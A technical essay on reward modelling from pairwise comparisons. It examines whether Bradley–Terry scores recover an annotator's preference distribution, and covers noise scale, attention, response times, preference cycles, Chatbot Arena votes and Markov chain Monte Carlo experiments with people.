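When a reward model is trained on perfectly consistent labels, no set of scores minimizes the loss. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the scores 3, 2 and 1 give an average loss of 0.251. The scores 30, 20 and 10 reduce it to 0.00003, and larger multiples reduce it further. The final size of the gaps between scores depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights, so it can't be used to infer how strongly the annotator prefers A.

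Even when choices are noisy, researchers have to choose the noise scale. In their simulations, Mikkola and colleagues (2025) set s to 0.780, which gives the noise a variance of 1. For the annotator in the worked example, this convention yields the distribution 0.547, 0.318 and 0.135, while the ratio rule yields 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both conventions are natural, and comparison data cannot distinguish between them, however much is collected.

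Comparisons can leave the distribution undetermined even though its probabilities must sum to 1, as an example in the 2024 paper by Mikkola and colleagues shows. The example has two outcomes, A and B, and Gaussian noise that acts on the difference between their probabilities instead of their log probabilities. If the expert picks A two times out of three, the difference p(A) − p(B) must be 0.431 times the standard deviation of the noise. Since the probabilities sum to 1, they are 0.715 and 0.285 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.608 and 0.392 if it is 0.5.

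The shape of the noise is easier to check. Suppose we fit three noisy-utility models to the comparisons of A with B and of B with C, and use each to predict how often A beats C. The predictions are 0.857 with Gumbel noise, 0.865 with Gaussian noise and 0.833 with exponential noise. Enough comparisons of A with C would rule out the wrong models, although separating Gumbel from Gaussian noise would take roughly 7,000 repeats of that comparison. Comparisons can therefore provide some evidence about the noise family, but finding the level requires other information.

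Mikkola and colleagues tested how much a wrong assumption about noise matters in practice. Their method assumed Gumbel noise with s = 0.780, while the simulated experts had other kinds and levels of noise. When the true scale was 5, the error rose from 0.366 to 0.599 on a target shaped like one crescent, but only from 0.440 to 0.500 on a pair of crescents and from 0.387 to 0.449 on a ring. Mikkola and colleagues call the results relatively robust. In theory, though, a method with this large a mismatch should return the target raised to the power 0.16, which is far flatter than the target itself. A likely explanation is that other errors already dominate. They report that the weight penalty also affects the estimated scale, and that the scale is hard to determine by fitting. If other errors do dominate, the test shows that the estimator tolerates a wrong noise assumption, but it doesn't close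 the theoretical gap.

### Changes of coordinates

When the outputs form a continuum, p* is a density, meaning probability per unit of some coordinate. The ratio of the densities at two outputs can depend on the choice of coordinate, so the ratio rule needs one more assumption.

Suppose an annotator compares square rooms with sides of up to 10 metres, and p* is uniform over side length. Under the ratio rule, the annotator is indifferent between a room with 2-metre sides and one with 8-metre sides. If the same distribution is described by floor area, the density per square metre is four times higher for the small room, because the same small increase in side length adds four times as much area at 8 metres as at 2. The ratio rule then predicts that the annotator prefers the small room with probability 0.8.

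Inference in the other direction is just as ambiguous. If the annotator is indifferent among all the rooms, the ratio rule gives a uniform distribution over either side length or area, depending on which is used as the coordinate. The probability of a room with sides under 5 metres is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Mikkola and colleagues face this problem because their method works in coordinates where the compared points are spread evenly. An appendix shows that the noisy-utility model keeps its form under the change of coordinates. Writing y = T(x) for the new coordinate, they take the new density to be proportional to p(T⁻¹(y)), so each point keeps its old density value up to a common factor. The comparison probabilities therefore stay the same, as they should, since relabelling the options cannot alter what an expert prefers.

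Describing the same belief in the new coordinates also requires multiplying the density by the Jacobian, the factor by which the transformation stretches or compresses the space at each point. The appendix omits this factor from the new density, so its invariance applies to the comparison probabilities but not to the distribution. In the notation of the wider family, keeping both the original belief and the original choices requires a nonzero g in the new coordinates.

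The factor matters when one maps samples back to the original coordinates. If one draws samples from the appendix's density and only reverses the transformation, they follow p multiplied by the sampling distribution instead of p. If the belief is a one-dimensional Gaussian and the compared points come from a Gaussian with three times its variance, the recovered variance would be a quarter too small. A footnote in the paper mentions an appropriate Jacobian transformation of the densities, which would correct this.

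This difficulty applies to continuous outputs such as robot movements, where speed and the logarithm of speed are equally valid coordinates. It doesn't affect text, because text is discrete and a reply has the same probability however one encodes it.

### Attention and default responses

Annotators can also miss errors. A fluent response may contain one that takes ten minutes to find. If half the annotators prefer that response to a correct one, a reward model will give the two similar scores, though anyone who had found the error would see a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden.

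Xing's model builds on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of acquiring it. The log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B are

ℓ(A, B) = d(A, B) + a(A, B) · (R(A) − R(B)).

R is the reward the annotator would assign after considering all the relevant information. The nonnegative multiplier a measures attention to the comparison. The default d covers influences such as presentation order, format and eye-catching details.

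Comparisons cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the log-odds exactly. In the worked example, the log-odds are 0.693 for A over B, 1.099 for B over C and 1.792 for A over C. Rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C reverse the order of preference, yet they fit these log-odds if attention is 1 throughout and the defaults are 1.693, 2.099 and 3.792, respectively.

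Ruling out defaults restores the order of the outputs but little else. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit the choices if the annotator's attention is 0.693 for A against B, 1.099 for B against C, and 0.896 for A against C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit equally well if the attention is 0.693, 0.122 and 0.179. In the second case, B is nearly as good as A and far better than C, but the annotator gives little attention to the difference between B and C.

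Xing also frames the problem using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive data are to small changes in a parameter. When the defaults are known, a label depends on the reward gap and the attention only through their product, so a gap of 4 with attention of 0.25 produces the same labels as a gap of 1 with full attention. The information matrix for the two unknowns therefore has rank one, meaning the labels provide information about only one combination of them. More labels on the same comparison scale up the matrix but do not raise its rank.

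This result allows attention and defaults to vary freely from one pair to the next, which is more freedom than most people would grant. If attention is constant and there are no defaults, the fitted scores equal R times a constant. But even consistent defaults can distort the scores. Suppose annotators consistently favour a familiar format, so that the default is a difference b(A) − b(B) between two format bonuses. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly with the score a · R + b, and a developer who checked only the fit would not notice that the scores also reflect a preference for formatting.

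Xing's target R is a considered judgment, while p* is whatever distribution governs the annotator's choices. A defender of the density view could therefore say that the careless annotator's p* favours fluent errors. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for using p* as the ideal generative model.

### Evidence about how annotators choose

Dumoulin and colleagues call the correct assumption essentially an empirical question, and do not claim that the comparisons justify the ratio rule. They advise developers to draw on mathematical psychology and on their own experience of annotators. This is reasonable, since most measurements rest on assumptions that the measurement itself cannot test. A thermometer reading, for example, depends on a law of thermal expansion that other experiments support. It remains open what other evidence could support the ratio rule, because further pairwise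 comparisons cannot distinguish it from rules that predict the same choices.

Luce's axiom suggests another definition of p*, in which p*(A) is the probability that the annotator would pick A if offered every output at once. If the axiom holds, the pairwise comparisons determine these probabilities, and f = 1 and g = 0 follow from the definition. Experiments with small sets of options can test the axiom. This is the best defence of the density view, but it gives p* a narrower meaning. In the worked example, an annotator with f = 2 and Gumbel noise would also pick A 60% of the time from the full set, while holding a belief or an ideal that gives A a probability of 0.473. Recovering that belief or ideal still requires knowing f.

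For continuous outputs, the definition must also specify the distribution of the options. Mikkola and colleagues consider an expert with exponential noise of precision s who picks from options drawn from a distribution λ. As the number of options grows, the density of the pick approaches one proportional to λ(x) · p*(x)^s. Choosing from all possible outputs is therefore equivalent to sampling from p* when λ is uniform and s = 1, but generally not otherwise.

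### Response times and stated strength

Another reply is to record more than the choice, such as how long it took. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in economics and psychology suggesting that faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. In one of the cited economics papers, John Clithero (2018) used response times and a model of the decision process to improve predictions of new choices.

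The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision times, shows what timing can add to choice data. In the model, evidence accumulates at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold h in favour of one option. If evidence is scaled so that the fluctuations have variance 1 per unit of time, and there is no initial bias, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2vh and the average decision time is (h/v) · tanh(vh).

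A careful annotator with v = 0.5 and h = 1 and a hasty one with v = 1 and h = 0.5 both choose the better option 73.1% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. But the careful annotator takes four times as long, 0.92 units of time compared with 0.23. If the model is right, choices and times together therefore separate caution (h) from strength of preference (v). They still measure strength only relative to the fluctuations, and turning v into a difference in log p* requires another assumption.

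Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set how much closer one bar was than the other, using four gap sizes including zero. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap (which bar was closer, and by how much), but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

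So response time does contain information that a single label lacks, though 0.035 bits is little when four possible sizes can carry up to 2 bits. The task was perceptual, and the difference was always visible. An annotator who overlooks a hidden error might well answer quickly, but the experiment had no such cases. It therefore gives only indirect support for using response time to tell close comparisons from hidden differences.

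*ResponseRank* assumes less about response times. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Comparing only within an annotator avoids mistaking a fast reader for a person with strong preferences. Other signals, such as a statement that a preference is clear or slight, can replace response time.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength determines a utility function up to a linear transformation. With a noiseless annotator, a sufficiently rich set of such rankings could establish that the gap between B and C is 1.585 times the gap between A and B. But a linear transformation can still multiply every gap by the same number, so if the utilities are log-probabilities, p* is known only up to a power. An unknown noise scale creates the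 same uncertainty. Fixing the power would take a judgment with an absolute meaning, such as that A is twice as probable as B.

In simulations where response times shortened as the utility gap grew, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues also found a higher correlation between true and predicted utility gaps. That correlation does not depend on the overall scale, so it cannot show whether a method has found the right power.

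Results on real preferences were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses, with four annotations for each pair. They trained with three signals of preference strength and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward model accuracy. Training with agreement among the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary method. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the recorded times were too long to be informative, because the crowdworkers also had to rate strength, judge several categories and write justifications.

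Agreement between annotators, the most useful signal, is a frequency of choices. If four annotators split three to one, the split gives a rough estimate of a comparison probability. Agreement therefore improves the estimate of the score differences, but it cannot help to choose between rules that imply the same probabilities. Response time and stated strength of preference are separate sources of evidence, but neither produced a clear gain in this test.

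## The view that a reward model learns a summary of comparison probabilities

Pukdee and colleagues start from the training data, whereas the density view starts from an annotator who follows a choice rule. They point out that comparisons come from many sources, including human annotators and AI labelling systems, and that these sources need not base their verdicts on hidden scores. They ask what preference information a dataset contains, regardless of its source, and how much of that information a Bradley–Terry model can represent.

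### The conditional preference distribution

Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected one. Let P(x, A, B) be the probability that a record has prompt x, with A preferred and B rejected. P(x, B, A) is then the probability of the same pair with the opposite verdict. The conditional preference distribution is

ω(A ≻ B | x) = P(x, A, B) / (P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A)).

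If A is preferred to B in 120 of 1,000 records and B is preferred to A in 60, then ω(A ≻ B) is 120/180, or about 0.667. The pair's frequency, 180 in 1,000, is part of the sampling distribution, not the preferences. The definition doesn't involve an annotator, utility or noise. It covers only pairs that occur in the data, since for any other pair the fraction is 0/0.

The conditional preference distribution is a table of comparison probabilities, one for each pair, and it can hold more information than p*. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the 45 probabilities can vary independently. A distribution over ten responses has only nine free numbers, because its ten probabilities must sum to 1. Most tables therefore do not come from any p* under the ratio rule.

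### When scores can represent the data

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the table if and only if there is a positive function h with

P(x, A, B) / P(x, B, A) = h(x, A) / h(x, B)

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that A beats B. In a Bradley–Terry model those odds are e^(r(A)) / e^(r(B)), so h = e^r satisfies the condition. Conversely, if h exists, the scores r = log h give the right odds. In the worked example, h can be 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, or any multiple of these numbers.

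The odds must therefore split into one factor for each response, and neither factor may depend on the other response. A much older equivalent condition, listed by Hamilton and colleagues, is the product rule, which Luce and Patrick Suppes discussed in 1965. It requires that, for any three items A, B and C, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance of the reverse cycle. In the worked example, both chances are 1/14.

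Annotators usually compare only some of the possible pairs. Xing's test for this case requires the log-odds to add up to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. Data without loops always pass this test. For example, if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, some set of scores will fit the two probabilities, whatever their values strictly between 0 and 1. A perfect fit may therefore mean only that the data are sparse.

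### Preferred and rejected responses from separate sources

The condition can hold even when nobody chooses between the responses. Suppose a developer draws the preferred response from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the rejected response from a distribution p₋. Leaving out the prompt, P(A, B) = p₊(A) · p₋(B), and the odds are

[ p₊(A) / p₋(A) ] / [ p₊(B) / p₋(B) ].

These odds factorise with h = p₊ / p₋, so the Bradley–Terry score is log(p₊ / p₋) plus a constant. This is the logarithm of a ratio of two densities, whereas under the density view the score is the logarithm of a single density.

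For example, suppose a strong model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The density ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. Treating the scores as log-probabilities gives the distribution 0.837, 0.140 and 0.023, which matches neither model's. The calculation would return the strong model's distribution only if the weak model were uniform.

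*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a dataset built this way, in which responses are paired with deliberately worse ones. For each prompt, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen 3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. The Olmo team used the pairs for DPO, which has the same loss as a reward model. If the draws are independent and the data unlimited, the Bradley–Terry fit is exact, although there is no annotator whose preferences p* could describe.

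Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If scores can represent a dataset's comparison probabilities, then some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities. For example, p₋ can be any distribution that gives every response nonzero probability, with p₊ proportional to p₋ · e^r. The actual data need not have come from independent sources. In the worked example, with the three pairs equally frequent, dividing each response's share of the wins by its share of the losses gives the ratio 13.1 : 4.8 : 1. Independent sources would have given 6 : 3 : 1, so the preferred and rejected responses are dependent even though the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

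Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Independence is sufficient but not necessary for a Bradley–Terry fit, so the test could wrongly indicate a problem with ordinary annotated pairs.

The distribution of preferred responses, p₊, is also different from p*, although the terminology can be confusing. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, tune a language model without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They prove under other assumptions that the language model converges to the "true human preference", by which they mean p₊. For annotated pairs, p₊ is the distribution of winners, so showing the annotator a different mix of pairs would change p₊ but not p*.

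### Pairs made by editing

Editing one response into the other makes the two strongly dependent. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled a response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had GPT-4-turbo improve it with as few changes as possible, and recorded the revision as preferred. One revision kept the outline of an answer about restaurants but corrected the number in Paris from two to three. On average, the two responses shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a response from scratch.

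Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified for pairs of an original and its revision. That depends on how the edits connect. If each original appears only with its own revision, the comparisons form no loops, and scores can put every revision above its original. The score gaps grow without limit because the revision always wins. But an editor might turn A into B by adding detail, B into C by softening the tone, and C into A by cutting the length. No scores can then put B above A, C above B and A above C.

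Misspecified data may still be useful. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best results by training on the edited pairs with a modified objective, which improved Llama's score on the MixEval-Hard benchmark by 7.65%.

### The closest Bradley–Terry fit

Whatever the source of the comparisons, training minimises the average divergence from their probabilities. If no scores can bring it to zero, the best fit is the set of scores with the smallest value of

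sum over pairs of q(A, B) · KL( ω(A ≻ B) ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) ),

where q(A, B) is now the share of comparisons that involve A and B, in either order. Pukdee and colleagues call this fit the KL projection of the conditional preference distribution onto the Bradley–Terry family, much as a shadow is the projection of an object onto a wall. A pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons has ten times the weight of one that makes up 1%.

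Setting the derivative with respect to r(A) to zero shows what the projection preserves:

sum over B of q(A, B) · σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of q(A, B) · ω(A ≻ B).

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model expects A to win, and the right side is the share that A does win. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins but not necessarily its record against each opponent. Hamilton and colleagues give the corresponding statistical result that, once we know how often each pair meets, the win totals contain all the information in the data about Bradley–Terry scores. In this sense the reward summarizes the comparison probabilities. A neural network that cannot give every response its own score will match the totals only approximately.

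When all pairs are equally frequent, the scores rank responses by total wins, as the Borda count does in voting. This can rank the wrong response first. In one version of Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority preferences give the order A, B, C. But B's two win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20, so the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time.

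### A cycle of preferences

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. An annotator might produce this pattern by judging one pair on accuracy, another on clarity and the third on brevity. Each log-odds is 0.847, so the sum around the loop is 2.54 instead of zero, and no set of scores can fit all three probabilities.

With equal sampling, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one opponent and 30% with the other. All the responses have the same total wins, so their fitted scores are equal and every predicted probability is 0.5. The average loss is 0.693, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence. An annotator who tossed a coin for every verdict would also produce equal scores and a loss of 0.693, all of it entropy, so a developer who looked only at the scores and the loss could not tell a cyclic preference from indifference.

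If A and C are never compared in the training data, there is no loop, and the model fits the two remaining pairs exactly by scoring A 0.847 above B and B 0.847 above C. It then predicts that A beats C with probability σ(1.695) = 0.845, but the true probability is 0.3. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the error, because they would also lack the pair.

The table shows how the fit changes with the share of comparisons between A and C, when the rest are split equally between the other two pairs.

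| Share of comparisons between A and C | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| One tenth | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.708 |
| One third | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One half | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.420 |
| True probabilities | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

A has the highest score in the top two rows and the lowest when half the comparisons are between A and C, even though the annotator's preferences are the same in every row. Under Theorem 1, the choice of pairs does not affect the target, but only because the ratio rule excludes cycles.

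### An experiment with and without a good fit

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on simulated data, where they knew the correct scores and comparison probabilities. They used 16 items as both prompts and responses, and defined target scores between −1 and 1 with a small neural network. In one dataset, the comparison probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores.

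To make a second dataset that did not fit, they chose groups of three responses and shifted some probability around each loop, making A more likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Each response gained as many wins against one opponent as it lost against the other, and each pair was compared as often as before. The win totals therefore did not change, and neither did the projection.

They then trained networks on samples of different sizes from each dataset and averaged the results of five runs. The score error below is the root-mean-square distance from the target scores, and the probability error is the average absolute error in the comparison probabilities.

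| Comparisons | Score error, data that fit | Score error, data that do not fit | Probability error, data that fit | Probability error, data that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The networks approached the same scores in both cases, and their final score errors differed only modestly given the variation between runs, but their probability errors stayed far apart. More data helped the networks find the projection, but it could not remove the distance between the projection and the true probabilities. How quickly the networks find the projection depends on the gaps between scores and on how the comparisons connect the responses.

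The result confirms that ordinary training behaves as the theorem predicts. The experimenters inserted the cycles themselves, so the result does not show how cyclic real preferences are.

### Cycles in real votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size, weighted by the number of votes. In simulations where the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, sampling noise alone produced an average remainder of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

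The cycles are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. A single score per chatbot thus summarizes these data almost completely. This finding does not apply directly to reward models, which score individual responses. Xing also notes that merging votes from many prompts and people can itself create cycles.

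### What remains of the density view

The summary view is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers the special case where the odds factorise with h = p*. It also allows that, with finitely many responses, the scores can always be converted into the distribution that best predicts the data under the ratio rule. A defender of the density view could call this the annotator's approximate preference distribution.

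The recovered distribution may not be the annotator's. In the cyclic example with equal sampling, it gives each response a probability of one third. If the developer stops asking for comparisons between A and C, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.620, 0.266 and 0.114, although the annotator has not changed. When the ratio rule fails, the recovered distribution depends partly on which comparisons the developer asks for.

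Scores can also perfectly represent some preferences that no p* could generate. If an annotator were indifferent among infinitely many texts, the comparison probability would be 0.5 for every pair, and equal scores would fit. But no probability distribution can give infinitely many texts the same probability. This case is mainly of theoretical interest, since a limit on length makes the number of texts finite.

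A developer who needs accurate comparison probabilities can use a model that doesn't score individual responses. Pukdee and colleagues describe a generative model of the joint probability of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. With enough data and flexibility, this model would recover the probabilities of 0.7 in the cycle, but it would not supply the single reward for each response that standard reinforcement learning needs.

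The loop condition also partly tests the choice rule. If the sum of one annotator's log-odds around a loop differs from zero by more than sampling noise can explain, then the ratio rule and every other rule in the wider family that Dumoulin and colleagues propose are wrong for that annotator. If the sum is zero, any of these rules could still be right, but it is also possible that the annotator has no distribution over responses.

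## Whether people choose by the ratio rule

Unlike the summary view, the density view depends on the ratio rule. Psychologists studied the rule for decades before anyone trained a reward model, so there is evidence about it from outside machine learning as well as from votes on chatbots.

### What the rule predicts

The ratio rule has two consequences that experiments can check. The first is additivity, which means that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, as in the worked example. The second is independence from other options. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 when only those two are offered, they must stay 2 to 1 when C is added. Pairwise data cannot test independence, because the test requires offering at least three options at once.

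An annotator who chooses in proportion to the square roots of p* passes both tests. An experimenter has to know p* in advance to show that choices reflect p* itself and not some power of it. Psychologists have therefore taught people a distribution and then tried to recover it from their choices.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with people

Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms draw samples from a distribution by taking a random walk. At each step the computer has a current object, proposes another, and either moves to it or stays. Under Barker's rule (1965), one standard recipe, the computer accepts a proposed move from x to y with probability p(y) / (p(x) + p(y)). Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), pointed out that this is the ratio rule, so a person who follows it can make the decision instead of the computer. The person chooses between the current object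 and the proposal without being told which is which, and the chosen object becomes the current one for the next step.

The worked example shows why this produces samples from p*. Suppose the walk is at A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each step proposes one of the other two responses at random. The probability of moving from A to B is 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1, and the probability of moving from B to A is 0.3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.1. The two probabilities are also equal for each of the other pairs, so the proportions stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the walk starts with different proportions, it approaches these. When the annotator instead saw each pair equally often, A made up only 50.8% of the winners. The walk raises A's share to 60% because a response stays on the screen as long as it keeps winning.

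Sanborn and Griffiths also gave a reason to expect the ratio rule. Suppose someone sees two objects, x and y, and learns that exactly one comes from a category c. Let p(x | c) be the probability of x under the category, and g(x) its probability under whatever process supplied the other object. With no reason to favour either object beforehand, the probability that x is the one from the category is

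p(x | c) · g(y) / ( p(x | c) · g(y) + p(y | c) · g(x) ).

If g is about the same for both objects, it cancels and leaves the ratio rule. But the resulting ratio is a degree of belief, and someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would always pick the likelier object. The derivation predicts choices only for people who choose each option with a probability equal to their belief that it is correct. Psychologists often observe this behavior, called probability matching, though motivated participants can pick the likelier option more consistently.

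Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, tested the method with drawings of fish that differed only in height. "Ocean" fish had heights spread evenly between 2.63 and 5.75 cm. Fish from a "fish farm" followed a normal distribution with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. Participants learned the two categories by guessing where single fish came from and getting feedback. Between blocks of training, they made 240 choices between two fish, picking the one from the farm. These choices determined the steps of three random walks with different starting heights. The experimenters dropped the first 20 steps of each walk and kept the other 60 as samples.

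They worded the question in three ways and assigned twelve people to each wording. In all three groups, neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the samples differed significantly from the trained value (p-values between 0.17 and 1.00).

The standard deviation matters most here. If people choose in proportion to p* raised to a power γ, the walk samples from that power of p*. Raising a normal distribution to the power γ leaves it normal but divides its standard deviation by √γ. Participants who chose in proportion to the square of the trained density would have produced a standard deviation of 0.28 cm instead of 0.39 cm. The match in standard deviation is therefore evidence that the exponent is near 1, which could never be learned from comparisons alone. The evidence isn't strong, because a test with about a dozen people per group can easily miss a moderate difference.

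In an earlier experiment, reported in 2007, Sanborn and Griffiths taught four groups of about ten people different farm distributions, with means of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and standard deviations of 0.13 or 0.31 cm. The samples reproduced the means well, but their standard deviations tended to be too large. Either an exponent below 1 or imprecise perception of height would have this effect. Sanborn and colleagues lean towards perception, because the overestimates appeared with these narrow distributions but not with the wider one, which had a standard deviation of 0.39 cm.

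Matching samples can also come from choices that break the rule. Simulations by Sanborn and colleagues show that a participant who ignores the heights on half the trials and sticks with the current fish still produces the right distribution in the long run. In a pilot without training between test blocks, one participant's three walks converged and then wandered together, which suggests that the category itself was changing during the test. An annotator's standards could drift in the same way over a long day of labelling.

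Later studies extended the method to objects that are harder to describe with numbers. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 1,271 photographs of faces, with participants choosing the happier or the sadder of two. Forty other people then rated averages of the chosen faces. They rated the averages from the "happy" walks higher than those from an earlier version of the method that used computer-generated faces. *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with People* (Leon Villagra, Otsubo and colleagues, 2020) gave each participant a short run and joined the runs. The results were nearly indistinguishable from those of the usual long runs. These studies show that the walks reliably produce sensible results, but they cannot test the exponent, because nobody knows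 the true distribution of happy faces.

The fish experiments remain the best evidence that a distribution can be recovered from human choices. However, they measured people's beliefs about where a fish came from, based on a single visible dimension, rather than their preferences between two texts.

### Similar options and other violations

Sanborn and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which the ratio rule fitted choices between two stimuli well, and later ones in which it did poorly with more options. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic objection, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In its best-known version, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under the ratio rule, each option now has a probability of one third. A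 real commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although neither option has changed.

Similarity can break additivity even when people choose between only two options. Suppose an annotator prefers reply A to a very different reply B 50% of the time. After a typo in A is corrected, the annotator prefers it to B 51% of the time. By additivity, the annotator should also prefer the corrected version of A to the original 51% of the time. But the two versions differ only in the typo, so the annotator might well prefer the corrected one 95% of the time, and then no set of scores could fit all three probabilities.

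Context can also favour one option directly. In the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982, adding an option that is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B draws choices towards A. In 1969, Amos Tversky produced cycles in people's choices using gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart.

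The bus example and the attraction effect require at least three options, but annotators of language models often see only two responses. In that case, the similarity effect in pairs is the more serious problem, because two samples from the same language model are often nearly identical.

### Additivity in votes on chatbots

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the similarity effect in votes from Chatbot Arena. Before using any votes, they sorted pairs of chatbots into versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted the model

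log-odds of A over B = k · ( r(A) − r(B) ),

with k = 1 for unrelated pairs and a separate multiplier k for each type of relative. If log-odds are additive across all the chatbots, every k should be 1.

| Relation | k, votes from 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, same votes with ties as half wins | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
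| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The main estimates use the 1.14 million votes left after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. The size of the effect for versions depends on how one handles ties, and the 2025 data are too few to settle it, but all the estimates of the multiplier are above 1.

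Additivity held closely for unrelated chatbots, however. Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. Additivity implies a slope of 1, and the slope for unrelated pairs was 0.99. The failure is therefore specific to related chatbots, and correcting for it hardly changes the ranking of the chatbots.

Votes between two chatbots were more lopsided when their answers were more alike in wording. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should have the opposite effect, because it would make pairs that are hard to tell apart look more evenly matched than they are.

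These results do not apply directly to reward models. Arena's scores describe a chatbot's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores a response to one prompt. Averaging over prompts can break additivity even if it holds on every prompt. Suppose that on one prompt A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9. Additivity then implies that A beats C with probability 0.988. On another prompt all three are equally good. Averaged over the two prompts, the probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.744 for A over C. If additivity held for these averages, the probability for A over C would be 0.845.

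Bakshi and colleagues checked one dataset of the kind used to train reward models, in which people compared summaries of the same text. When both summaries came from the same language model, the multiplier was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. But the effect did not appear when they analyzed only the training portion of the data, and they regard the question as unresolved.

### Menus of three answers

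To test independence from other options, Bakshi and colleagues used AI annotators, whose menus they could control. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four others judged the answers, making 138,400 choices from menus of two or three. The test compares two menus that both contain an answer from one model and an answer from an outsider. In one menu, the third answer comes from a close relative of the first model. In the other, it comes from an unrelated model about as strong as that relative. If independence holds, the odds of choosing the outsider's answer over the first model's are the same in both menus.

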